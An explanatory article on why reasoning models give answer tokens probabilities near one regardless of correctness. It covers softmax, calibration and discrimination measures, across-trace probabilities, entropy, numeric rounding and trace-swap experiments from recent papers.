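# Why reasoning models' answer-token probabilities sit near one and say little about accuracy

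## Token probabilities, reasoning traces and measures of confidence

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the *reasoning trace*, before it answers. The *answer tokens* are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that make up the final answer, such as a letter or the digits of a number. The model assigns a probability to each token, and researchers have long treated the answer token's probability as the model's confidence in its answer. In reasoning models, that probability is usually very close to one, whether the answer is right or wrong.

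In an invented example, a model is asked how long a train journey lasts if it starts at 9:40 and ends at 13:15. The options are (A) 3 hours 25 minutes, (B) 3 hours 35 minutes, (C) 3 hours 45 minutes and (D) 4 hours 35 minutes. The model writes that 9:40 to 12:40 is three hours, that 12:40 to 13:15 is 25 minutes, and that the total is 3 hours 25 minutes. It answers A with probability 0.999, but the right answer is B. Anyone who read 0.999 as the chance of being correct would expect only one such answer in a thousand to be wrong.

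*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports a similar real case, in which a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) answered 3 inches when the truth was 2. The probability of the wrong answer rose sharply as the trace converged on it, and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning. A probability of 0.999 is not unusual. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses per question from three models of the open-weight Qwen3 family on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. At least 97.6% of each model's responses had an answer-token probability above 0.99, although the models get between 67% and 81% of the test questions right.

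### From scores to probabilities

At each step a language model computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that token *i* with score $z_i$ gets

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose that in the train example A scores 12, B and C score 4 each, D scores 3, and everything else is negligible. Softmax then gives A a probability of 0.9992, and B and C about 0.0003 each. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, even a modest lead produces a high probability. Against a single rival, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 7 gives 0.999. Raising the lead from 7 to 10 raises the probability only from 0.9991 to 0.99995, so differences that are plain in the logits are hard to see in probabilities this close to one.

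The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 1 gives 0, and lower probabilities give negative values: 0.999 becomes about −0.001, 0.9 becomes −0.105 and 0.5 becomes −0.693. Researchers use logarithms because the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. They also average log-probabilities over long texts. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) averages them over whole agent transcripts and treats a more negative mean as a sign that the model spread its probability more widely.

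### Where the answer sits, and which copy counts

A reasoning model typically writes its answer several times. In the train example, "3 hours 25" first appears in the working. The model may then write "let me check", redo the sum and get the same result. The trace closes with a line stating that the answer is A. The visible response that follows often summarizes the reasoning in a sentence or two and gives the final letter or, in mathematics, a number in a box. Each copy of the answer has its own token probabilities.

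In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models repeat an answer they have already reached. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, and had another language model mark every line of a trace that stated a candidate answer. Human checkers reviewed 100 responses containing 426 marked candidates and accepted 94% of the marks. Depending on the model, between 17% and 48% of tokens came after the first candidate. More than 90% of the steps from one candidate to the next kept the same answer or went from one correct answer to another, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. On easier problems, the first candidate came earlier and more repetition followed it.

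Researchers nearly always score the last copy of the answer. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) describes grading the single answer at the end of the response as the standard approach, and confidence measurements mostly do the same. Yaldiz and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the final decision token, given everything before it. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, let the model write until it reaches the marker "Answer:" and then apply softmax to the logits of the option letters alone. They take the option with the highest probability as the answer and use that probability as its confidence. Welch and colleagues ask for the answer between a pair of tags and score the tokens inside.

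Reading the answer from the wrong position can make a model seem much less accurate than it is. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small models to reason on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, but their grading script still read only the first character of the output. Measured mean accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.14, well below chance, because the outputs now began with words like "The" or "Let". When they appended "Final answer:" to the same reasoning and had the models produce one letter, mean accuracy returned to 0.81.

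Letters are convenient to score because each is a single token. Numbers and names often take several tokens, and the usual score is then the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "23" digit by digit. The score is the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" given "2". If those probabilities are 0.99 and 0.98, the score is about 0.97. The probability of "2" as a first token also includes answers such as 20 and 21, so "2" is the whole answer only if the next token ends the response.

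Multiplying token probabilities tends to give longer answers lower scores, even when the model is equally sure of each token. Ten tokens at 0.99 each, for example, multiply to 0.90. Averaging the log-probabilities instead of adding them, then exponentiating, corrects for length and gives the same answer a score of 0.99. Welch and colleagues report both the product and *perplexity*, which is one divided by this length-normalised probability. For reasoning models the choice often matters little, because final answers are short. In their experiments, answers averaged between one and four tokens, after traces that averaged between 41 and 1,879 tokens. On a benchmark with one-token answers, the product and the length-normalised probability are identical.

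### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is *calibrated* if its values match observed accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. It *discriminates* if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, whatever the values are. A score can have either property without the other, as the table shows with ten invented answers, six right and four wrong. The last three rows give measures that the following paragraphs define.

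| Answer | Outcome | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.999 | 0.6 | 0.998 |
| 2 | right | 0.998 | 0.6 | 0.997 |
| 3 | right | 0.997 | 0.6 | 0.996 |
| 4 | right | 0.996 | 0.6 | 0.994 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.995 | 0.6 | 0.999 |
| 6 | right | 0.994 | 0.6 | 0.992 |
| 7 | right | 0.993 | 0.6 | 0.990 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.992 | 0.6 | 0.995 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.991 | 0.6 | 0.993 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.990 | 0.6 | 0.991 |
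| ECE | | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
| AUROC | | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PRR | | 0.87 | 0 | −0.16 |

Score A is badly calibrated but separates right answers from wrong ones well. Score B is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between answers at all. Score C uses the same ten numbers as A, assigned to the answers differently, and is both badly calibrated and poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

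**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures calibration. One sorts the answers into groups by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

With ten groups of equal width, all of A's scores fall in the group from 0.9 to 1. Their average is 0.9945 and accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is the difference, 0.3945. C has the same scores and so the same ECE. Yaldiz and colleagues prefer groups with equal numbers of answers, but with two groups of five, the ECE is still 0.3945 for both A and C.

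When every score sits near one, ECE is close to the error rate. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model that Yaldiz and colleagues tested, gets 32.5% of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong and has an ECE of 29.9 points. Such a model can improve its ECE by getting more answers right, even if its confidence becomes no more informative. A low ECE can also mislead, as score B shows. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore also look at the spread of the scores, and treat a model as uncalibrated in practice if its scores cluster in a narrow range.

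**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Under score A, the right answer scores higher in every pair except the two where answer 5 outranks answers 6 and 7, so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. Under B, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Under C, the right answer scores higher in exactly 12 pairs. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

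The **prediction rejection ratio (PRR)** also measures discrimination, using the error rate among the answers that remain as the ten answers are discarded one at a time, lowest score first. Under score A, the error rate is 0.40, 0.33, 0.25, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20 and then zero. A perfect ranking would reach zero after four rejections, while discarding at random leaves the error rate at 0.40 on average. Averaged over zero to nine rejections, score A lowers the error rate by 0.25 and the perfect ranking lowers it by 0.29. The PRR is the ratio of these two reductions, 0.87. Score C has a negative PRR even though its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because its highest score belongs to a wrong answer, which remains after all the others have been discarded. Welch and colleagues chose PRR as their main measure because it depends little on the model's accuracy, which matters when reasoning changes accuracy and confidence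 together.

The difference between A and C matters in practice because poor calibration, unlike poor discrimination, is easy to repair. The standard repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one constant, chosen on held-out questions, before the softmax. With two options per question, dividing by ten would lower A's scores to between 0.61 and 0.67 without changing their order, and cut its ECE from 0.39 to 0.03. It would do the same for C's ECE but leave C just as useless for finding mistakes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes AUROC as unaffected by temperature scaling, but that is strictly true only for two options. With more, rescaling can reorder some answers, though Gao and colleagues point out that this need not improve the ranking. A reasoning model's near-one probabilities might therefore be a compressed version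 of a good score, and only a measure of discrimination can show whether they are.

Comparing ECE between papers also requires care, because it can be calculated from the raw probability of the chosen letter or from that probability divided by the total probability of all valid letters, and both results are called ECE. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed both for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The two values differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones.

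### Why token probability was an attractive score

Token probability takes almost no extra computation to obtain, because the forward pass that produces the answer also produces its probability. It requires no second prompt asking how sure the model is and no repeated sampling. Welch and colleagues, by contrast, generated ten responses per question to measure agreement across samples, and reasoning makes each response long. Anyone who runs a model locally can read the logits, and many commercial interfaces return token probabilities. If these probabilities were reliable, a system could accept answers above a threshold and send the rest to a larger model or a person.

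OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted accuracy against the probability that GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D on part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The pre-trained model, which had only learned to predict text, was highly calibrated, which was early evidence that answer-token probabilities could be trusted. Calibration was significantly worse after post-training, which turns such a model into an assistant. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B, a small open model, when scoring the meaning of answers instead of single tokens. The pre-trained version and one fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version further trained on human preferences, which was significantly miscalibrated.

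Even after post-training, token probabilities could separate right from wrong answers better than a model's stated confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. The probabilities of the option letters separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the models' own confidence ratings in words or numbers. Kumaran observes that in such models, the letter probabilities reflect how the model weighs the options at the moment of choice. A reasoning model has usually written down its choice before it produces the letter.

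## The answer's probability given one trace and given the question

Suppose the model, having answered A to the train question with probability 0.999, attempts it again. This time it adds the minutes correctly, arrives at 3 hours 35 minutes and answers B, also with probability 0.999. Both probabilities can be this high because each is conditional on a different trace. Once a trace has arrived at a time, the matching letter is nearly the only one that could follow, and the first trace ended in "3 hours 25 minutes", which matches A. Neither probability measures how often the model would arrive at A or B over many attempts, and neither depends on which answer is right.

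### Four different probabilities

Let $Q$ be the question, $R$ the reasoning trace and $A$ the model's answer. The answer-token probability is $P(A \mid Q, R)$, which is conditioned on the one trace the model has just written as well as the question.

The across-trace probability, $P(A \mid Q)$, has only the question in its condition. It averages the answer-token probability over every trace the model could write, weighting each trace by its own probability:

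$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r).$$

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* defines an answer's probability given the question as the total probability of all outputs that a function assigns to that answer, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. Nobody can list all the possible outputs, so researchers sample some and count how many give each answer. The paper's experiments used 50 responses per question. If an answer's true share is 0.70, the standard error of the estimate is 0.06 with 50 responses and 0.14 with ten. The estimate also depends on the sampling settings. A model that always takes the most probable next token writes the same trace every time, which leaves only one trace to average over.

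The model can also answer at once, with no trace. The probability it then gives its answer, the *direct-answer probability*, is also conditional on the question alone, but it can differ from the across-trace probability because it comes from a different computation. A model that answers the train question at once has to add the times within a single forward pass, while a model that reasons can spread the sum over many tokens. The two probabilities would agree only if the model could predict from the question which answers its own traces would reach, and how often. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that on hard mathematical problems, a model usually cannot make this prediction until it has finished reasoning. The paper reports training small sets of add-on weights for Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to output the distribution of the model's eventual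 answers immediately after the question. Where the output came close to the true distribution, the model's sampled answers also tended to be well calibrated.

For a reasoner that obeys the rules of probability, the expected belief after reasoning equals the belief before it, which is called the martingale property. The across-trace probability satisfies it automatically, because it is the average of the probabilities after reasoning, but the direct-answer probability need not. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested the property on forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and acceptance decisions on conference papers. A judge model scored the belief each response expressed at its start and end, and a regression tested whether the starting belief predicted the change. It did across models and domains, and beliefs tended to move further in the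 direction they already leaned. These scores come from a judge's reading of the text, so they do not measure the gap between direct-answer and across-trace probabilities, but they make it unsafe to assume that the gap is zero.

Unlike the model's answer-token, across-trace and direct-answer probabilities, the probability that the answer is correct depends on the answer key. If an examiner finds a misprint in the train timetable and the right answer changes from B to A, the model's accuracy changes, but the other three probabilities stay the same because its weights and prompt haven't changed.

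The probability of being correct also depends on what one already knows. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) distinguish the probability of a correct answer given only the question from the probability given the question, the trace and the answer. They train models to state the first probability before reasoning, using the share of sampled responses that are correct as the target. Models state the second after reasoning, and the target is whether that particular response is correct. A right and a wrong response to the same question therefore have the same target before reasoning and opposite targets after it. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) similarly distinguishes uncertainty about a query from uncertainty about an answer once a particular trace exists.

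The across-trace probability of the right answer equals the share of responses to the question that are correct. Someone without the answer key can't determine accuracy from across-trace probabilities, because they don't know which answer is right. If 70% of responses give A, the model's accuracy on that question is 70% if A is right and at most 30% if B is right.

### How the trace uses up the uncertainty

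Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. In bits, it is

$$H(A) = -\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a),$$

which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 when one outcome is certain. The conditional entropy $H(A \mid Q)$ is the average uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows the question. $H(A \mid Q, R)$ is the average uncertainty for someone who has also read the trace. Mutual information measures how much the trace tells such a reader about the answer:

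$$I(A;R \mid Q) = \sum_{q,r,a} P(q,r,a)\log_2 \frac{P(a,r \mid q)}{P(a \mid q)\,P(r \mid q)}.$$

By the product rule, $P(a,r \mid q)$ equals $P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q,r)$. The factor $P(r \mid q)$ cancels, and the fraction becomes $P(a \mid q,r)/P(a \mid q)$. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the sum splits in two:

$$I(A;R \mid Q) = -\sum_{q,r,a} P(q,r,a)\log_2 P(a \mid q) + \sum_{q,r,a} P(q,r,a)\log_2 P(a \mid q,r).$$

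The left-hand sum, with its minus sign, is $H(A \mid Q)$, and the right-hand sum is $-H(A \mid Q,R)$. Rearranging gives

$$H(A \mid Q) = I(A;R \mid Q) + H(A \mid Q,R).$$

The uncertainty about which answer the model will give is the part that the trace resolves plus the part that remains at the answer token. If the trace always states the answer, almost no uncertainty remains at that token. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) uses this kind of conditioning to explain why answer entropy was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones in one vision-language model, though it did better in another.

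Mutual information is never negative, so reading the trace cannot raise the answer's entropy on average, but a single trace can raise it. Suppose that 95% of traces give A a probability of 0.999, while the other 5% give A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy is 0.17 bits before any trace is read, 1 bit after one of the evenly split traces, and 0.06 bits on average over all traces. A low answer-token probability can therefore occur, and it may well be informative when it does.

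The uncertainty about the answer that the trace removes, $I(A;R \mid Q)$, is also at most $H(R \mid Q)$, the entropy of the traces for a given question. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning of language-model agents, calls a fall in $H(R \mid Q)$ entropy collapse. If a model writes nearly the same trace every time, its answers hardly vary, and the across-trace probability approaches one along with the answer-token probability.

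None of these entropies depends on which answer is right. A model that starts at 0.5 for each of two answers and ends at 0.999 for the wrong one has reduced its entropy from 1 bit to 0.01, while the right answer's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues prove in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) that a fall in answer entropy does not by itself imply that the right answer has become more probable. On their account, the two go together only if the steps that reduce entropy also raise the right answer's probability on average. In tests of sixteen open-weight models, this condition did not hold reliably for models that had only been pre-trained. It generally held better after further training, but could weaken on problems too hard for the model. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also reports that answer entropy ends up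 low whether the final answer is right or wrong.

The decomposition can also use the correct answer in place of the model's own. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) does this to measure how useful a reasoning chain is. The drop in entropy then shows how much the chain narrows down the correct answer, rather than how much it determines the answer the model is about to give.

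### A question with a 70/30 split

Take a question with two possible answers. The model's traces end in A 70% of the time and in B 30% of the time. Whichever answer a trace reaches, the answer token gets probability 0.999 and the other letter gets 0.001. The across-trace probability of A is

$$0.7 \times 0.999 + 0.3 \times 0.001 = 0.6996,$$

or about 0.70. The entropy of a 70/30 split is about 0.88 bits, and the entropy left at the answer token is about 0.01 bits. The trace therefore resolves about 0.87 bits, or nearly 99% of the uncertainty. An observer who looks only at the answer token sees the remaining 1%.

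If A is right, the model is correct about 70% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.999, so confidence exceeds accuracy by about 0.30. If B is right, the excess is about 0.70. The probability of A must still average 0.70 over all traces. Confidence exceeds accuracy because the usual confidence score is the probability of the letter the model chose, and the model chooses after the trace has made one letter nearly certain.

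Welch and colleagues test Monte Carlo sequence entropy, which averages the negative log-probabilities of the answers from several sampled responses. As they note, the measure does not capture disagreement between responses, even though it samples several of them. If seven responses answer A and three answer B, each with probability 0.999, the average is about 0.001 in natural logarithms, the same as if all ten answered A. In terms of the decomposition, the measure estimates $H(A \mid Q,R)$ and leaves out $I(A;R \mid Q)$. The fraction of answers that match the most common one is 0.7 in the first case and 1 in the second.

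The 70/30 question shows poor calibration, but it takes at least two questions to show a failure of discrimination. The table below has three invented questions, with ten traces each. The direct-answer and across-trace columns give the probability of the answer that most traces reach, and accuracy is the share of the ten answers that are right.

| Question | Direct-answer probability | Answer-token probability | Across-trace probability | Accuracy |
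|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Misleading | 0.60 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The easy and hard questions together produce 17 right answers and three wrong ones, all with probability 0.999. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. If we instead score each answer by the fraction of its question's ten traces that gave it, right answers score 1.00 or 0.70, wrong ones score 0.30, and the AUROC is 1. The information that separates the two questions is in how the traces differ from one another, which the probability of a single answer token doesn't measure.

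On the misleading question, every trace makes the same mistake, perhaps because the model has learned a wrong fact or misreads the question the same way each time. The across-trace probability of the wrong answer is therefore 1.00. Adding these ten wrong answers to the other twenty lowers the AUROC of the across-trace score from 1 to 0.46. The mix is extreme, with one misleading question in three, but it shows that agreement between traces measures the model's consistency. Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the model's mistakes vary from trace to trace.

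The across-trace probability can also be too low. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that when base models reasoned before answering school mathematics problems from GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in only a weak plurality of traces. If 60% of traces reach the right number and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right even though its across-trace probability is only 0.60.

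### Compression and disconnection

*Compression* means that the scores fall in a narrow band near one, and *disconnection* means that they no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. The two often appear together in reasoning models, but either can occur alone, and only compression is easy to undo.

Temperature scaling undoes it by stretching the scores. With two options, the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals the lead of one logit over the other. Dividing all logits by a temperature $T$ divides the log-odds by $T$. At $T = 5$:

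- A probability of 0.999 has log-odds of 6.91, which become 1.38 and convert back to about 0.80.
- A probability of 0.9999 has log-odds of 9.21, which become 1.84 and convert back to about 0.86.

The gap between the two scores grows from 0.0009 to about 0.06, which is wide enough for a person to see and for a system to set a threshold inside. But their order stays the same, so if the answer at 0.9999 is wrong and the one at 0.999 is right, the wrong answer still scores higher after scaling. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) points out that for yes/no questions this is true at any temperature, because the rescaling is monotone. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) notes that if human reviewers have time to check a fixed number of answers and take the lowest-scoring ones, they will check the same answers after any strictly increasing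 transformation of the score.

With more than two options, changing the temperature can change how questions rank by the probability of their top answer. Suppose that on one four-option question the top logit leads its nearest rival by 5 and the other two by 20, giving a probability of 0.9933. On another, the top logit leads all three rivals by 6.2, giving 0.9939. At a temperature of 5, these probabilities become 0.71 and 0.54, so the order reverses. High temperatures give more weight to the number of plausible rivals, and whether this improves the ranking depends on whether wrong answers tend to have more plausible rivals than correct ones.

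Temperature scaling can hide the fact that scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If every answer scores 0.999 and 70% are right, a temperature of about 8.2 changes every score to 0.70. The scores are then as well calibrated as score B in the ten-answer table, and just as uninformative. Finlay and colleagues warn similarly about a model that states its average accuracy for every question.

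The near-one scores that Yaldiz and colleagues found are evidence of compression but not, by themselves, of disconnection. Showing disconnection requires measuring the ranking or directly testing what affects the answer token's probability. Because the final token's log-probabilities can be heavily saturated in reasoning models, Kumaran instead asks for an answer 95% of the way through the trace and applies temperature scaling to the option probabilities there.

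### When near-one becomes exactly one

Rounding can erase the differences between probabilities compressed near one, so that they can no longer be ranked. Computers store numbers with a limited number of binary digits, and the gaps between storable numbers are much wider near one than near zero. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an example in which a score has a perfect AUROC although two of its three values are $8 \times 10^{-10}$ and $7.99 \times 10^{-10}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores those two as different numbers, but it would store probabilities of $1 - 8 \times 10^{-10}$ and $1 - 7.99 \times 10^{-10}$ both as exactly 1.

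Models often run in 16-bit formats to save memory and time. Bfloat16 (BF16) is less precise than FP16 but covers a wider range. The table shows how each format rounds probabilities near one. Its last column gives the logit lead over a single competing token at which the stored probability becomes exactly 1.

| Format | Gap just below 1 | Stored as exactly 1 | Logit lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
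| BF16 | 0.0039 | above about 0.998 | 6.2 |
| FP16 | 0.00049 | above about 0.9998 | 8.3 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000006 | above about 0.99999997 | 17.3 |

In BF16, 0.999 and 0.9999 both round to 1. Temperature scaling cannot separate them afterwards, because the log-odds of 1 are infinite and stay infinite when divided by any temperature. Sun and colleagues note more generally that a monotone recalibration cannot create distinct values, so a score with four values offers at most four thresholds. Printing probabilities to only a few decimal places causes the same problem.

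BF16 rounds the ten values of score A, which lie between 0.990 and 0.999, to four distinct values. Of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer then scores higher in 15, ties in seven and scores lower in two. With half credit for ties, the AUROC is 18.5/24, or 0.77, compared with 0.92 before rounding. FP16 keeps all ten scores distinct and leaves the AUROC at 0.92.

Ties similarly lower AUROC in real data, even when rounding doesn't cause them. *B-CARE* (2026) proposes a score with only seven possible values for finding errors in stance classification, the task of deciding whether a text supports or opposes something. When the researchers broke the ties with a second, much finer score and otherwise kept the original order, the AUROC rose to between about 0.77 and 0.79.

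Rounding can also happen earlier, in the logits. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can store only multiples of 0.125, so two answers with slightly different leads may end up with the same lead. Computing the softmax in 32-bit arithmetic afterwards cannot restore the difference. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) measured this effect on ACSIncome, a dataset for predicting people's incomes. Rounding two language models' label logits to BF16 left 132 and 177 records exactly on the decision threshold, compared with 10 and 26 after rounding to FP16. These ties occur where the model is least sure, rather than at probabilities near one, but rounding produces them in the same way.

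An AUROC of 0.5 can therefore come from scores that carry no information or from informative scores that rounding has made equal. Computing the logits in 32-bit arithmetic and ranking the answers by the gap between the two largest logits can distinguish these cases, because the gap keeps growing after the probability has rounded to 1. If that ranking is also no better than chance, extra precision will not help.

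## What happens when a model is given reasoning for a different answer

If an answer token's probability depends mainly on the trace, replacing the trace with one that reaches a different answer should move the probability to that answer. Yaldiz and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used CommonsenseQA and OpenAI Moderation, a set of messages that the model labels "Safe" or "Unsafe". Before replacing any traces, they checked whether the models ever give their own answers a moderate probability.

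### Sixty-four responses per question

Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question at temperature 1, drawing each token with the probability the model gave it, so the traces for one question could differ. The table shows the share of responses with an answer-token probability above 0.99 on both datasets.

| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 97.62% | 98.93% | 99.85% |
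| OpenAI Moderation | 99.80% | 94.62% | 97.16% |

The study examined whether reinforcement learning could favour responses that end in a well-calibrated probability, but found almost no such responses. Model size made no consistent difference. The share of these responses rises with size on CommonsenseQA, but the smallest model has the highest share on OpenAI Moderation.

Many of these near-certain answers must be wrong. Qwen3-4B labels 74.1% of the moderation test messages correctly. If its sampled responses are about as accurate, at most 74.1% of them can be both correct and above 0.99. Since 94.6% are above 0.99, at least 20.5% must be above 0.99 and wrong. A system that accepted every answer above 0.99 would therefore accept at least 79% of the model's wrong answers. The same calculation for CommonsenseQA gives at least 93% for Qwen3-1.7B and 99% for Qwen3-8B.

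Yaldiz and colleagues don't report whether the few answers with probabilities below 0.99 were wrong more often, or whether right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones within the narrow band.

### One swap, step by step

The second experiment keeps the question and changes the trace. An invented example shows the procedure on CommonsenseQA, where the prompt lists five options:

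1. The model reads "Where would you put milk to keep it cold?" with the options (A) oven, (B) refrigerator, (C) bookshelf, (D) garden and (E) wallet. It writes that refrigerators keep food cold and answers B with probability close to one.
2. The researchers pick another question at random from those in the same dataset where the model's trace led to a different letter. Suppose it asks where people borrow books, and the trace concludes that the answer is D, library.
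3. They delete the trace about milk and put the trace about libraries in its place. The question about milk and its five options stay as they were.
4. The model produces its most probable letter, and the researchers record the letter and its probability.

The model now usually answers D, even though D stands for "garden" in the question about milk. On OpenAI Moderation, the labels keep their meaning, but the swapped trace describes a different message from the one in the prompt. The next table shows how often the answer changed to the swapped trace's label.

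| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 92.15% | 96.88% | 99.42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 100.00% | 92.36% | 96.85% |

Yaldiz and colleagues plot the probabilities of the changed answers and describe them as extremely close to one. The models assigned about the same probability to an answer taken from an irrelevant trace as they had to their own.

### Extraction or assessment

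Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the model extracts its answer from the trace's conclusion without assessing the trace. If it did assess the trace, the mismatch between milk and libraries should have made it return to B or at least lowered the probability of D. On their account, the answer token's probability measures how strongly the trace indicates a label. In the notation of the previous section, $P(A \mid Q, R)$ hardly depends on $Q$ once $R$ contains a conclusion.

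The swap is good evidence that the question rarely changes the answer in these models. It is weaker evidence that the question has no effect on the answer token's logits, because softmax can turn a large change in logits into a tiny change in probability. Suppose B leads its nearest rival by 16 logits after the model's own trace, but D leads by only 8 after the swapped trace because the question still raises B's logit. Counting only the top two answers, the leading answer's probability is 0.9999999 in the first case and 0.9997 in the second, which look identical in a plot. The logits would show whether the swap reduced the lead this way, but the paper reports only probabilities.

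The paper also assumes that swapping the trace makes the model more uncertain, because the new reasoning conflicts with the model's earlier belief about the question. It concludes that the answer token doesn't reflect this uncertainty, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty itself. The new trace may have replaced the old belief, leaving no uncertainty to reflect. One could check by having the model continue reasoning after the swapped trace many times and counting how often it returns to B.

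Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, provide indirect evidence that a model's internal activations can reflect a conflict that barely shows in its token probabilities. They put a wrong number into an earlier step of multi-step arithmetic problems and tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B with and without reasoning. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. No token-probability signal they report exceeded 0.70. But the probe was close to chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong, so it did not provide a usable estimate of the answer's accuracy. Detecting a wrong number is also different from being unsure of an answer.

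### Conflicting traces about the same question

In normal use, a trace about libraries never follows a question about milk, so the swap might show only how models handle nonsense. Li, Shi and Li (2026) created a more natural conflict in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*. They took questions that a model answers from supplied paragraphs and edited the paragraphs to support a different answer, for example by changing the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. The model wrote a trace from the edited paragraphs. The researchers then restored the original paragraphs, kept the trace and asked for the answer. They also ran the test in the other direction, and kept only cases where each trace clearly stated the answer supported by the paragraphs it was written from.

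When the models answered directly after the trace, they repeated its outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of cases across models and datasets. The models came from three families, including Qwen3 with up to 32 billion parameters, and they answered in short phrases instead of single labels. Extraction therefore isn't limited to very small models, multiple-choice letters or irrelevant traces. Larger models were a little less likely to follow the trace. On HotpotQA, one of the two datasets, Qwen3-4B followed the restored paragraphs in 8.7% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 21.4%. Li and colleagues recorded the answers but not their probabilities, so their results can't show whether the outdated answers also had probabilities near one.

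They then gave the same models the same traces and paragraphs in a separate request, with reasoning switched off and the trace included in the user's message. The table shows how often each model followed the current paragraphs.

| Model | HotpotQA, directly after trace | HotpotQA, separate request | MuSiQue, directly after trace | MuSiQue, separate request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
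| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

The separate request put the paragraphs after the trace, and for two of the models this order accounted for most of the difference. When the trace came last, Gemma4-E4B followed the paragraphs 36.4 percentage points less often on HotpotQA, and Qwen3-14B 31.3 points less. For gpt-oss-20b the drop was only 7.2 points, so most of its difference came from moving the trace out of the model's own reasoning and changing the instructions.

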